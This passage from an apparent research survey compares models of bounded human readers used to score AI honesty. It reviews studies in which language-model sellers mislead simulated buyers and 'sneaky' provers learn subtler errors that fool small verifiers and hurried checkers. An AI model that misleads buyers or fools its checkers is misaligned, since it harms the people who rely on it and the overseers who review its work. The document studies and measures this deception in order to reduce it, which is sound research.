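$$L_1(w\mid u)\propto S(u\mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here P(w) is the listener's prior, and ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the message is true in state w and 0 otherwise. U is the speaker's payoff, and a higher α makes her choose the best message more consistently. In the standard model the payoff is ln L₀(w | u), so the speaker tries to inform the listener. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* adds b ln L₀(w* | u) to this payoff, where w* is what the speaker wants the listener to believe and b is the strength of that motive.

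Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins estimated b from a game with 723 participants. A contestant sees five hidden sticks, each one to nine inches long, and shows one to a judge, who decides whether the five sticks average more than five inches. Participants first said which stick they thought a contestant would show, then played the judge. Two thirds expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence. When these people saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from a contestant arguing for "longer", their average rating fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others' average rating was 50.1.

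The best estimate of b was 2.26. The pragmatic listener model fitted the first group and the literal one fitted the second, so a single model would have misdescribed many participants. There was weaker evidence for the pragmatic account over rivals in which the listener doesn't reason about the speaker. On one measure of fit, the pragmatic account scored about 3 points better than its closest rival, but each score had a standard error of about 9.

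The pragmatic listener is limited in how many rounds of reasoning she does, but within each round she makes no mistakes. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, adds further limits. The result is the Bounded Pragmatic Listener, who judges whether a claim is true or false:

$$\mathrm{BPL}(w\mid u;k,\beta,N)\propto \hat S_{k-1}(u\mid w)\,\tilde P_\beta(w)$$

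The recursion depth k is 0 if the reader takes the claim at face value, 1 if she asks why the speaker made it, and 2 if she also considers what the speaker wants her to think others believe. She actually uses a depth of at most d + 1, where d is the number of attributions in the claim. For example, "Unemployment is at 2%" has no attributions, and "Senator X claims unemployment is at 2%" has one.

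The parameter β controls how much of her prior she keeps. In the implementation, with γ as the credibility of the source from 0 to 1,

$$\tilde P_\beta(w)\propto\gamma\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}P(w)+\frac{1}{\beta+1}\cdot\frac12\right)+(1-\gamma)\cdot\frac12$$

Suppose a reader would give a claim a 10% chance of being true if she had time to think. With β = 1 and a fully credible source, her compressed prior is 30%. If γ falls to 0.5, her compressed prior rises to 40%. It is odd that a less credible source makes her more inclined to believe a claim she already doubted. This happens because the formula moves her prior towards 50% as credibility falls, whichever side of 50% she started on.

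The sample size N is the number of similar claims the observer recalls when judging how likely the speaker was to make a particular claim. Emotional, repeated and recent claims come to mind more easily. A claim she has seen nine times, with the highest scores for emotion and recency, gets a weight of about 5.3, compared with 1 for a claim with none of these features. Madhyastha argues that an observer with a small N therefore gives vivid claims too much influence. But the formula also divides by the probability of recalling each claim, which cancels this effect on average. It therefore predicts erratic judgements more clearly than a steady bias towards vivid claims.

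Madhyastha tested the model on 5,000 claims from each of two datasets. LIAR contains statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and MultiFC draws on 26 fact-checking sites. Nine simulated readers, from very limited to nearly rational, judged each claim, and a simple classifier used their beliefs to predict the fact-checkers' labels. Its AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.930 on LIAR and 0.840 on MultiFC. A baseline using four features of the wording and metadata scored higher on MultiFC, at 0.879.

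The baseline also scored a perfect 1 on LIAR, but Madhyastha discounts this result because the baseline's inputs included each speaker's history of false statements, which was compiled from the same fact-checks as the labels. The simulated readers' priors came from that history too, so the 0.930 is also hard to trust.

A more basic problem is that no human readers took part. The test measured whether the model could identify false claims, whereas a good model of a limited reader should predict that the reader will believe many of them. The limits on depth and sample size also made almost no difference overall. Relaxing either one changed the correlation with the labels by 0.002 or less, while removing the compression of the prior lowered it from 0.526 to 0.462.

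Depth mattered more for the 427 LIAR claims that contained an attribution. The average error on these was 0.450 at depth 0, 0.510 at depth 1 and 0.340 at depth 2. Madhyastha infers that people who notice who is speaking, but don't question the speaker's motives, may be easier to deceive than people who notice neither. Testing this prediction would require an experiment with people.

Researchers could estimate all three parameters from such an experiment. Attributed claims would help them estimate k, claims from sources with known records would help with β, and varying how often people had seen a claim would help with N.

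### Naive trust

Abdulhai and colleagues describe a much simpler listener for their conversations about houses. She assumes that whenever the seller mentions a feature, what the seller says is true with probability 1 − ε. If θ is the seller's statement about a feature, φ the truth and "–" an omission,

$$P(\theta=\phi\mid\theta\neq -)=1-\varepsilon$$

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage. If the seller says that it does, Bayes's rule raises her estimate to 90%. If she had started at 20%, her estimate would rise to 69%. If the seller doesn't mention a garage, her estimate stays the same, because she has no view about when sellers leave things out.

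This observer's assumption about the seller can be wrong, but she updates on it without error. She doesn't consider that the seller wants to sell the house, and she uses the same ε for every statement, however convenient it is for the seller. If she also treats each statement as independent evidence, a second mention of the garage raises her confidence from 90% to 98.8%, although she has learned nothing new.

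ε is among the easiest parameters in these models to measure. A researcher can ask people for a probability before and after they read a statement, then solve for ε. If ε differs between kinds of source, the size of the differences would show how inaccurate it is to use a single value for all of them.

### Noisy choice

A person may draw the right conclusion and still act on it badly. Boltzmann rationality models this by making better options more likely without making them certain. If R is the reward from an action a and h is what the person has observed, then

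$$P(a\mid h)\propto\exp\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid a,h]\big)$$

A higher λ, which many papers write as β, means more consistent choices. At λ = 0 the person picks at random.

The customer can either buy a substitute present for $20 or accept an expected cost of $24. If λ is 0.5 per dollar, she makes the better choice 88% of the time. If λ is 0.1, she does so 60% of the time, but multiplying the stakes by ten would raise this to 98%.

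*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses noisy choice to model a person working with an AI assistant, and her beliefs can still be perfectly calibrated. Noisy choice therefore affects a score based on her decisions but not one based on her beliefs, unless the developer treats her answers as actions.

The formula also has no term for the length or difficulty of a message, so it predicts the same pattern of mistakes for any two messages that lead to the same beliefs, even if one takes an hour to read. Researchers can estimate λ by offering people choices with known rewards. If 73% of people choose an option worth $1 more than the alternative, λ is about 1 per dollar. This estimate may not hold for other kinds of choices.

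### Costly attention

Under rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, a person decides how much to learn before she acts. Every bit of information has a price κ, and she chooses what to notice so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R(a,y)]-\kappa\,I(Y;A)$$

where y is the state of the world and I(Y; A) is the mutual information between the state and her action. It is large if what she does depends closely on what is true.

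Half of the shop's parcels are local, and 90% of those arrive on time. The other half come from overseas, and only 10% of those do. A long shipping page gives the origin of the same customer's parcel. If she ignores the page, she should buy the substitute, which costs her $20. If she learns the origin, she buys the substitute only when the parcel is from overseas, and her average cost falls to $13. But learning the origin takes one bit of attention, so if attention costs $7 per bit, she saves nothing overall.

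She does better by reading with partial attention, which lowers her total cost to about $18.50. Failing to buy the substitute for an overseas parcel is the more expensive mistake, so she focuses on avoiding it. She buys the substitute for 98% of overseas parcels, but also for 32% of local ones, where it isn't worth the money.

This model explains why a person may miss something she could easily have understood. It doesn't account for difficulty, because κ is a penalty per bit of information, however hard that information is to work out. "Locker 89" and "the smaller prime factor of 8,633" identify the same locker, so they carry the same penalty. The standard version also leaves out order and tone, and it assumes that the person knows in advance which mistakes are worth avoiding. A researcher could estimate κ by varying the stakes and recording how people's mistakes change.

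### A language model as the observer

Instead of writing a formula, a developer can give a language model the question and the message and ask for probabilities:

$$f(x,z)=p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid \text{instructions},x,z)$$

θ stands for the model's trained weights. This observer can read any text and may respond to tone, order and emphasis, which most of the formulas above ignore. It is also practical for training. Abdulhai and colleagues define the naive listener by a formula, but even they measured the buyer's beliefs with a language model.

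When a language model plays the observer, its limits come from its size, training data and instructions, and nobody has written them down. A developer can ask the model to answer as a hurried customer would, but it still has all its knowledge and reasoning ability.

On 50 LIAR statements, Madhyastha compared the formula-based listener with a version that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, for several steps. Both used the same k, β and N, but their beliefs correlated at only 0.184. The average belief in false claims was 45% for the formula-based listener and 28% for the other version, so the three parameters did not determine how gullible the listener was.

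One of the language model's tasks was to imagine which similar claims an average news reader would remember, and whether that reader would remember them as true or false. The share of these claims that it marked false correlated at 0.562 with how false the original claim was. Madhyastha presents this as a success because the model had not seen the labels. But it may be a fault in an observer model, because the language model may have drawn on its own knowledge of which claims were false, which an average reader might not have.

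A developer can only compare the model's answers with people's, and repeat the comparison whenever the model or the instructions change, because there is no single parameter to measure.

### What each observer makes of an omission

Suppose a booking assistant describes a restaurant as "Italian, ten minutes' walk, about $30 a head". It knows the restaurant's hygiene rating but doesn't mention it. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The assistant never misstates a rating, but it leaves out 90% of the 1s, 55% of the 2s, 15% of the 3s and 5% of the 4s and 5s.

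These rates are close to those in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), which reports an experiment with 324 people. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. Receivers earned more when their guess was closer to the number, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. Senders reported 11% of the 1s and 44.5% of the 2s, but over 80% of the 3s and over 90% of the 4s and 5s.

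The observers read the restaurant's missing rating very differently:

| Observer | Chance that the rating is 1 or 2 | Average estimate | Extra log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor in V | 85% | 1.71 | 0 |
| Naive trust | 40% | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| Pragmatic listener, depth 1 | 64% | 2.21 | 0.18 |
| Pragmatic listener, depth 2 | 72% | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited strategic reasoning | 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

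If V contains a predictor that can detect that the rating is missing, the best predictor in V has learned the assistant's habits. The naive observer keeps her prior when the rating is omitted.

The pragmatic listener at depth 1 has to work out the assistant's habits. She assumes that the assistant wants a high estimate and that a literal listener who sees no rating will expect a 3. With α = 1, the assistant would then leave out a rating s with probability 1/(1 + e^(s−3)), which is 88% for a 1 and 12% for a 5. At depth 2, she assumes that the assistant expects her to reason this way and to estimate 2.21 instead of 3. The Bounded Pragmatic Listener could not reach depth 2, even with k = 2, because the description of the restaurant contains no attribution, which limits her depth to at most 1.

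The last row is the prediction of standard economic theory. A restaurant with a 5 gains from showing it, so a missing rating means 4 or less. But then a restaurant with a 4 gains from showing its rating, and so on, until a missing rating can only mean a 1. This observer's logic is valid, but she wrongly assumes that the assistant reasons as far as she does. The assistant often leaves out 2s, and she gives them no probability, so her log loss is infinite.

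When senders stayed silent in the experiment, receivers who got no feedback guessed 2.24 to 2.28 on average, while those who learned the true number after every round averaged 1.90. Both groups' averages fall between the naive observer's estimate and the best predictor's. The depth-1 pragmatic listener's estimate is close to the average guess of receivers without feedback, although α = 1 was chosen for convenience rather than fitted to the data.

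Noisy choice can produce almost the same average. A receiver might have exactly the best predictor's beliefs, the experiment's payoffs and a λ of 0.025 per unit of payoff. Her guesses would then average 2.26, because careless guesses are more often too high than too low when most of the hidden numbers are small. The average guess therefore can't show whether people misunderstood the silence or understood it and guessed carelessly. An honesty score based on beliefs would treat these cases differently, because the careless receiver, unlike the depth-1 listener, reaches an accurate conclusion.

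After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked participants how often senders had reported each number. Receivers correctly thought that senders had reported almost none of the 1s, but they underestimated how often senders had reported higher numbers, especially 2s and 3s. So at least part of the receivers' error came from mistaken beliefs. Many people who shrewdly withheld low numbers as senders were too trusting as receivers. A model that gives each person one fixed depth of reasoning would mispredict how some of these people behave in one role or the other.

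## Systems trained against a simulated observer

An observer model can supply the reward during training. The agent writes a message, the observer model reads it and reaches a conclusion, and a learning algorithm makes messages that lead to good conclusions more likely. Training takes tens of thousands of messages, too many for people to read, so researchers have used language models as observers. Three experiments from 2024 and one from 2025 show how this can work. The 2024 experiments are early demonstrations, and most of their agents had seven or eight billion parameters, which was small even then.

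### Paragraphs that state probabilities

Band and colleagues trained a language model to write paragraphs that leave readers with accurate probabilities. They started with Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and used trivia questions with known answers from the TriviaQA dataset. Another language model rewrote each question as a request for a paragraph. For example, a question about the classic novel in which a boy hides in an apple barrel (*Treasure Island*) became a request to write about that novel.

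The original model stated unreliable claims as confidently as reliable ones. To change this, Band and colleagues began with a step called summary distillation. The model wrote eight paragraphs for the same request. Claude 2, a more capable language model from Anthropic, merged these into one and gave each claim a level of confidence based on how many of the eight contained it. If seven named *Treasure Island*, the summary might give that title a probability of nearly 90%. Band and colleagues then used 10,000 requests to train the original model to write such summaries directly. The method relies on the model's answers varying more when they are less reliable.

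Band and colleagues introduced the observer in the next step, reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out messages and training favours those that earn a high reward. Because consulting Claude 2 about every paragraph would have been expensive, they trained a cheaper surrogate reader to imitate its conclusions, using another 20,000 questions. The surrogate consists of two networks. One lists the answers that a paragraph offers to the question, and the other assigns each listed answer a probability. Any answer not on the list gets a probability of zero.

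For a request q, a paragraph z and a question x with the correct answer y, the agent's reward was essentially

$$\log \tilde f(x,z)_y-\lambda\Big|1-\sum_{y'}\tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Big|-\beta\log\frac{\pi(z\mid q)}{\pi_0(z\mid q)}$$

where f̃ is the surrogate reader, π is the agent during training and π₀ is the agent after summary distillation.

The log term is the conclusion score. A floor of 0.0001 on the probability limits the loss from one confident mistake to about 9.2. The plain log rule puts no limit on this loss.

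The λ term is needed because the surrogate reader rates each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. Without this term, a paragraph that led the reader to give 100% to both *Treasure Island* and *Kidnapped* would get the top score whichever was correct. With λ set to 5, that paragraph loses 5 points. Band and colleagues prove that any λ above 1 makes the score strictly proper again.

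The β term penalises the agent for drifting from its starting point. This discourages strange texts that the surrogate reader might respond well to but a person would not.

Band and colleagues compared the resulting model with a version of the same model they trained for factual accuracy by rewarding it whenever a paragraph gave the correct answer. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was correct, and calibration error is the average gap between the reader's confidence and accuracy.

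| Agent | Accuracy, simulated reader | Calibration error, simulated reader | Accuracy, human readers | Calibration error, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After summary distillation | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The agent trained for accuracy states no confidence, so readers take it to be certain, and its calibration error is the share of questions it gets wrong. Most of the improvement therefore comes from stating confidence at all, which the model learned before any observer had scored it. The difference between the last two rows is the observer's contribution. This difference is clear with the simulated reader, but with human readers the error fell from 0.163 to 0.116, and the 95% intervals around these figures overlap slightly.

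A stronger model could do nearly as well without this training. When Band and colleagues showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, eight examples of summaries with stated confidence, its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.119 and its accuracy was 80%.

The trained agent also had a lower calibration error than the accuracy-trained one on unfamiliar material: 0.213 compared with 0.439 on science exam questions, and 0.342 compared with 0.620 on biomedical questions. But on the biomedical questions, readers' confidence still differed from their accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points.

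Band and colleagues also asked for biographies of 500 people and checked every factual claim, since a reader might rely on any part of a paragraph. Their agent's error was 0.266, compared with 0.601 for the accuracy-trained agent. The share of correct claims also rose from 40% to 47%, which they attribute to the agent making more claims that are correct but imprecise. Such claims, for example that an engineer has influenced car design, are rarely wrong but tell the reader little.

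To test their system with human readers, Band and colleagues screened 117 people in two qualification rounds and kept 15. These people read paragraphs on 1,008 questions and reported how much confidence each paragraph expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was correct. They could see the correct answer and had instructions to read literally. The test therefore shows that people can recover the probabilities stated in a paragraph, but not what someone who wanted to know the answer would have believed after reading it.

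Band and colleagues later dropped five of the 15 because their agreement with Claude 2 had fallen sharply since the qualification rounds. These five may well have stopped reading carefully. That would justify excluding them from most studies, but careless reading is one of the limits a bounded observer is meant to represent. The surrogate reader doesn't represent it either, since its task is to find every answer in a paragraph and weigh each one.

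People's confidence ratings for the fully trained agent correlated with Claude 2's at 0.626, and with one another's at 0.886 in a sample of 5% of the material. So the surrogate reader had learned from a model that rated the paragraphs somewhat differently from people.

### Answers that sound right

Confidence stated as a percentage leaves readers little to interpret, but people also judge confidence from tone and detail. Language models often sound confident and give specific details whether or not they know the answer. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) describe models that invented a backstory, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema, to support an answer. They trained models to sound confident only when their answers were right.

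Their observer was Mistral-7B, a small language model that had to accept or reject each response. They instructed it to pretend that it knew nothing about the world and to judge only how the response was phrased. Because it still tended to accept answers it would have given, they also blanked out the answer, so the observer might see "I'm 100% sure that [ANSWER REMOVED] wrote *Paradise Lost*."

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues generated ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A response counted as accepted if the observer's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median. They then ranked the four possible outcomes:

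$$U(\text{right, accepted})=U(\text{wrong, rejected})>U(\text{right, rejected})>U(\text{wrong, accepted})$$

This gave them 13,785 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response to the same question. They trained the agent with direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Under this ranking, a wrong answer that sounds unsure is as good as a right answer that sounds sure, and a wrong answer that the observer accepts is the worst outcome.

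Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained another agent to prefer right answers to wrong ones, regardless of acceptance, to find out what the observer contributed. They measured how well the observer's probability of accepting an answer separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Mistral-7B as the agent, the score was 0.54 before training, 0.58 after training for correctness and 0.74 after training with the observer. Across three base models of different sizes, the agents trained with the observer beat those trained for correctness by 13 points on average.

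Five people then played a trivia game in which the agent's answers came from a "teammate". They saw answers to 100 questions from Mistral-7B before and after training. They gained a point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost a point for accepting a wrong answer and lost half a point for rejecting a right one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues left out answers that the players already knew, which was about a fifth of them. The remaining decisions were:

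| Decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 10 | 24 |

After training, the players accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted 17 of the 41 the agent gave. They accepted right answers about as often as before. The agent gave about as many wrong answers as before, so the improvement came from how it presented them. This is a strong result for a method whose observer was a small model judging tone, but it comes from five people and one agent.

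Part of the change came from the agent declining to answer. In the automated tests, Mistral-7B declined under 1% of questions before training and 25% afterwards, although the training data contained no examples of declining. It would have got most of these questions wrong, but it had answered a third of them correctly before training, so some users lost an answer they could have used.

The agent also became more authoritative when it was right. When asked what month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100% and added "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users may find this off-putting.

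The ranking may help to explain the tone. Once the observer accepts a right answer, it ranks the same whether it sounds 70% or 99% certain. Sounding more certain only makes the observer more likely to accept it. The log score that Band and colleagues used would discourage overstating certainty. If the agent has a 70% chance of being right, wording that a reader takes to mean 70% has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 2.00 bits for wording that she takes to mean 99%.

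### What readers already know

Both experiments set aside what readers already know. Band and colleagues told every reader to ignore prior knowledge, while Stengel-Eskin and colleagues told the simulated observer to do so and removed answers that people knew. This is reasonable for measuring what a message conveys, because someone who knows the answer doesn't need the agent. But real readers often have a view before they start, and their conclusions depend on it.

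Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and an agent correctly writes that B is 70% likely. A reader with no prior view concludes 70%. A second reader was 90% sure of A. If she treats the agent's estimate as independent evidence and applies Bayes's rule, she concludes that B is only 21% likely. A third reader already put B at 70% because she had read the encyclopaedia the agent learned from. If she also treats the estimate as independent, she concludes 84%, although she has learned nothing new. An observer model without prior knowledge gives the message the same score in all three cases.

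Such an observer also gives the agent no reason to address a misconception. For the reader who was sure of A, the most useful sentence might explain why people tend to believe A and what is wrong with it. That sentence doesn't help an observer who has never heard of A, so including it doesn't raise the agent's score.

People can also use their knowledge to catch mistakes. The observer that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used can't see the answer, so it would accept an absurd one stated confidently. Their human players could see the answers and may have had hunches about questions they couldn't answer, so their decisions in the trivia game may reflect those hunches as well as the wording.

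Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their agent on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which many people hold false beliefs. Their training raised the truthfulness of Mistral-7B's answers from 0.27 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 after training for correctness alone, and lowered their informativeness from 0.99 to 0.90. But language models graded the answers, and nobody checked whether a person who held one of these false beliefs would have given it up after reading them.

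### A seller and a buyer

Abdulhai and colleagues gave their observer initial beliefs because belief misalignment compares the listener's beliefs before and after a conversation. They studied four kinds of conversation. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist encourages a patient to live healthily, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two negotiators divide a set of items. Language models played all the roles, and nothing in the listener's instructions suggested that the other side might deceive it.

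Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight existing models before any special training. Ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and often uses human ratings, had mixed effects on belief misalignment. It lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition conversations, but raised that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house conversations. The researchers suggest that this training makes models better at pursuing a goal, and that deceiving the buyer helps the seller.

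They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to be a less deceptive seller, using roughly 9,700 pairs of conversations about houses. The reward came at the end of the conversation, so it could reflect the combined effect of several statements that each seemed harmless. The table shows some results on held-out conversations. Task reward measures how well the seller did its job.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
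|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained for task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Best reinforcement learning for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best result, 0.11, is 77.6% below the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. Instructing models to be truthful was much less reliable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given this instruction scored 0.75, the worst result in the comparison, while Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 0.33.

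The figure of "77.6% less deception" is hard to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues report belief misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, but their formula can give negative values. If they rescaled it linearly, 0.5 means the buyer's beliefs were as accurate after the conversation as before. The instruction-tuned seller would then have done almost no net harm, and the trained seller would have informed the buyer well. The sellers would still rank in the same order, but the percentage would depend on where the scale's zero was set.

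The trained seller's task reward was also about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned model's. The seller that Abdulhai and colleagues trained only for task reward did no better, so the training procedure, rather than honesty, may be responsible for some or all of the loss. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations roughly halved the instruction-tuned model's misalignment with almost no loss of task reward, which suggests that a seller can mislead buyers less and still do its job.

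The comparison of trained sellers uses the same measure that was used to reward them. It therefore shows that training improved the simulated buyer's beliefs, but a person talking to the same seller might not form the same beliefs.

### Solutions that a small model can check

The observers so far had little trouble reading the message. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied worked solutions to grade-school maths problems, which can be hard to read. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes.

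Researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to reach correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, were slower and less accurate than with solutions from the model before training. An ideal observer would have had no difficulty with the longer solutions, so a score based on such an observer would not have shown that they were harder for people to check.

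Kirchner and colleagues then made the observer part of the training. They call the agent the prover and the observer model the verifier. The verifier is a much smaller language model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In their main example, the verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. This gap in size represents the observer's limits.

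The prover is instructed to be either "helpful", writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", writing incorrect solutions that convince it. At the start of each training round, Kirchner and colleagues train a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover against this verifier. The observer model stayed the same throughout the other three experiments, but here each new verifier learned from attempts to fool earlier ones.

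Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem under the same instruction. Let s be 1 if the solution is correct or incorrect as instructed, and −1 if not. The reward that worked best was

$$R=\begin{cases}s\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This reward puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. A helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution that the verifier rates less convincing than average, but only −0.2 for an incorrect one with V′ = 0.2. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse.

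The formula has a drawback for honesty because it gives a helpful prover no incentive to signal doubt. When the prover makes a mistake, it loses less if the solution looks slightly better than average than if it looks wrong. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their agent for signaling doubt. Here the protection against convincing mistakes has to come from the verifier, which improves from round to round.

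As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them as well as the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds, and the contractors missed more of them. This is further evidence that hurried people tend to miss the mistakes that a small verifier misses. But it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, so it deserves less weight than the results for the helpful prover.

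Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier, so theirs is the only one of the four experiments to vary how limited the observer is. Results were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the prover was weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed the problems seen with the smallest and largest verifiers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if legibility depends on the observer being limited but able to check the work.

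Larger verifiers are also harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool finished verifiers. Some of these attacks succeeded against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fourth round. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded after the first round within the 8,000 training steps allowed. A developer therefore has a reason to enlarge the observer model, but may lose legibility if it becomes too large.

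The verifier's size and the contractors' 45 seconds are different kinds of limit, and nobody had matched them. It is encouraging that the training helped people anyway. But training both the prover and the verifier required correct answers that a program can check, which grade-school maths has.

### What the observer added

Each of the four studies includes agents trained without the observer, which helps separate the observer's effect from the effect of training in general. The human tests are harder to compare because people had a different task in each study.

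| Study | Limit on the observer model | What people did | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Had to ignore its own knowledge | Reported a paragraph's confidence with the correct answer in view | Calibration error of 0.116, compared with 0.163 before the observer was used |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Saw the phrasing but not the answer | Accepted or rejected answers they didn't know | 17 wrong answers accepted, compared with 32 before training |
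| Abdulhai and colleagues | Had no warning of deception | Rated how deceptive conversations were | No human result in the comparison of trained sellers |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Was much smaller than the agent | Judged solutions within 45 seconds | Solutions as easy to judge as the original model's, with more of them correct |

The trivia game that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran comes closest to testing an honesty objective, because people had to reach a conclusion about something they didn't know. But it measures that conclusion only coarsely, since someone who accepts an answer may be 60% or 99% confident in it. Band and colleagues collected probabilities, but from people who had already seen the answer. A stronger test would ask people who don't know the answer for their probabilities before and after they read the agent's message.

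Such a test would also need a realistic time limit, which only Kirchner and colleagues imposed. Band and colleagues trained their agent to write for a reader who takes in every percentage in a paragraph. A biography that gives nearly every claim its own confidence level suits that reader well. Someone with 45 seconds might be better served by two firm facts and a warning that the rest is uncertain.

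## Whose limits the model should copy

The choice of whose conclusions an honesty score should count can reverse the ranking of two messages. Research can't settle that choice, although it can show what different readers conclude from a message.

Suppose an AI system writes notices about medicines, each answering a yes-or-no question such as whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol. The system can write in technical or plain language. Experts (such as pharmacists) and novices (such as most patients) read the same notices. The table gives invented Brier losses for each group.

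| Notice | Experts | Novices | Average, if 80% are experts | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| Plain | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.16 |

The technical notice does better on average, while the plain one does better under a rule that counts only the worse-off group. Both rules use the same four losses, so a developer couldn't decide which rule to adopt by measuring those losses more precisely.

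The observer model could copy the average reader, the reader who is easiest to mislead, or a reasonable person. It could also copy the person who actually receives the message, either as she is or as she would be with more time and information.

### The average and the worst case

Averaging counts every reader's error equally and gives the lowest total error, but it can allow a large error in a small group. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question has a Brier loss of 0.25, so novices with no prior view would be better off not reading the technical notice. The average also depends on who else is reading. The technical notice has the lower average whenever more than two thirds of the readers are experts, so sending it to more pharmacists could make it the better choice by this measure, although the patients would be as wrong as before.

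A developer who wants an average should average the readers' losses, and not build a single "average reader" from their conclusions. Suppose a parcel has a 60% chance of arriving by Friday, and the shop's assistant writes "There's a fair chance." Half the customers take this to mean 30% and half take it to mean 90%. The average conclusion is exactly 60%, so an average reader would have an expected loss of 0.24, the lowest possible. Every real customer is 30 points out and has an expected loss of 0.33. In general, for n readers with probabilities q₁ to qₙ and an average of q̄,

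$$\frac1n\sum_i (q_i-y)^2=(\bar q-y)^2+\frac1n\sum_i(q_i-\bar q)^2$$

The last term measures how much the readers disagree, and a score based on the average reader leaves it out.

Scoring by the most easily misled reader protects the people least able to protect themselves. Courts have sometimes interpreted consumer law this way. The textbook chapter *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* quotes a US appeals court as saying that the law protected the whole public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous".

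The rule stops working when the audience is large, because someone will misread almost anything. If one reader takes every notice to mean the opposite of what it says, clear notices score as badly as confusing ones, or worse. Even without such a reader, the rule ignores everyone except the worst reader, so it would choose the plain notice over the technical one even if 99% of the readers were experts.

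### The reasonable person in consumer law

Consumer protection regulators have had to decide for decades whose misunderstandings count. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead "the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to her detriment, about something likely to affect her choices. Two commissioners dissented, and critics objected that deception would be harder to prove than under the earlier test, which required only that a statement have the capacity to deceive.

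Under the new standard, a company isn't liable for every misreading. The statement quotes a 1963 decision about people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A baker elsewhere may still sell "Danish pastry", because the people who misunderstand are few and unrepresentative. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough for deception. The FTC doesn't specify a percentage, but if the novices in the medicine example count as reasonable, they could well be a significant minority at 20% of readers. The technical notice might then be deceptive even though it has the lower average loss.

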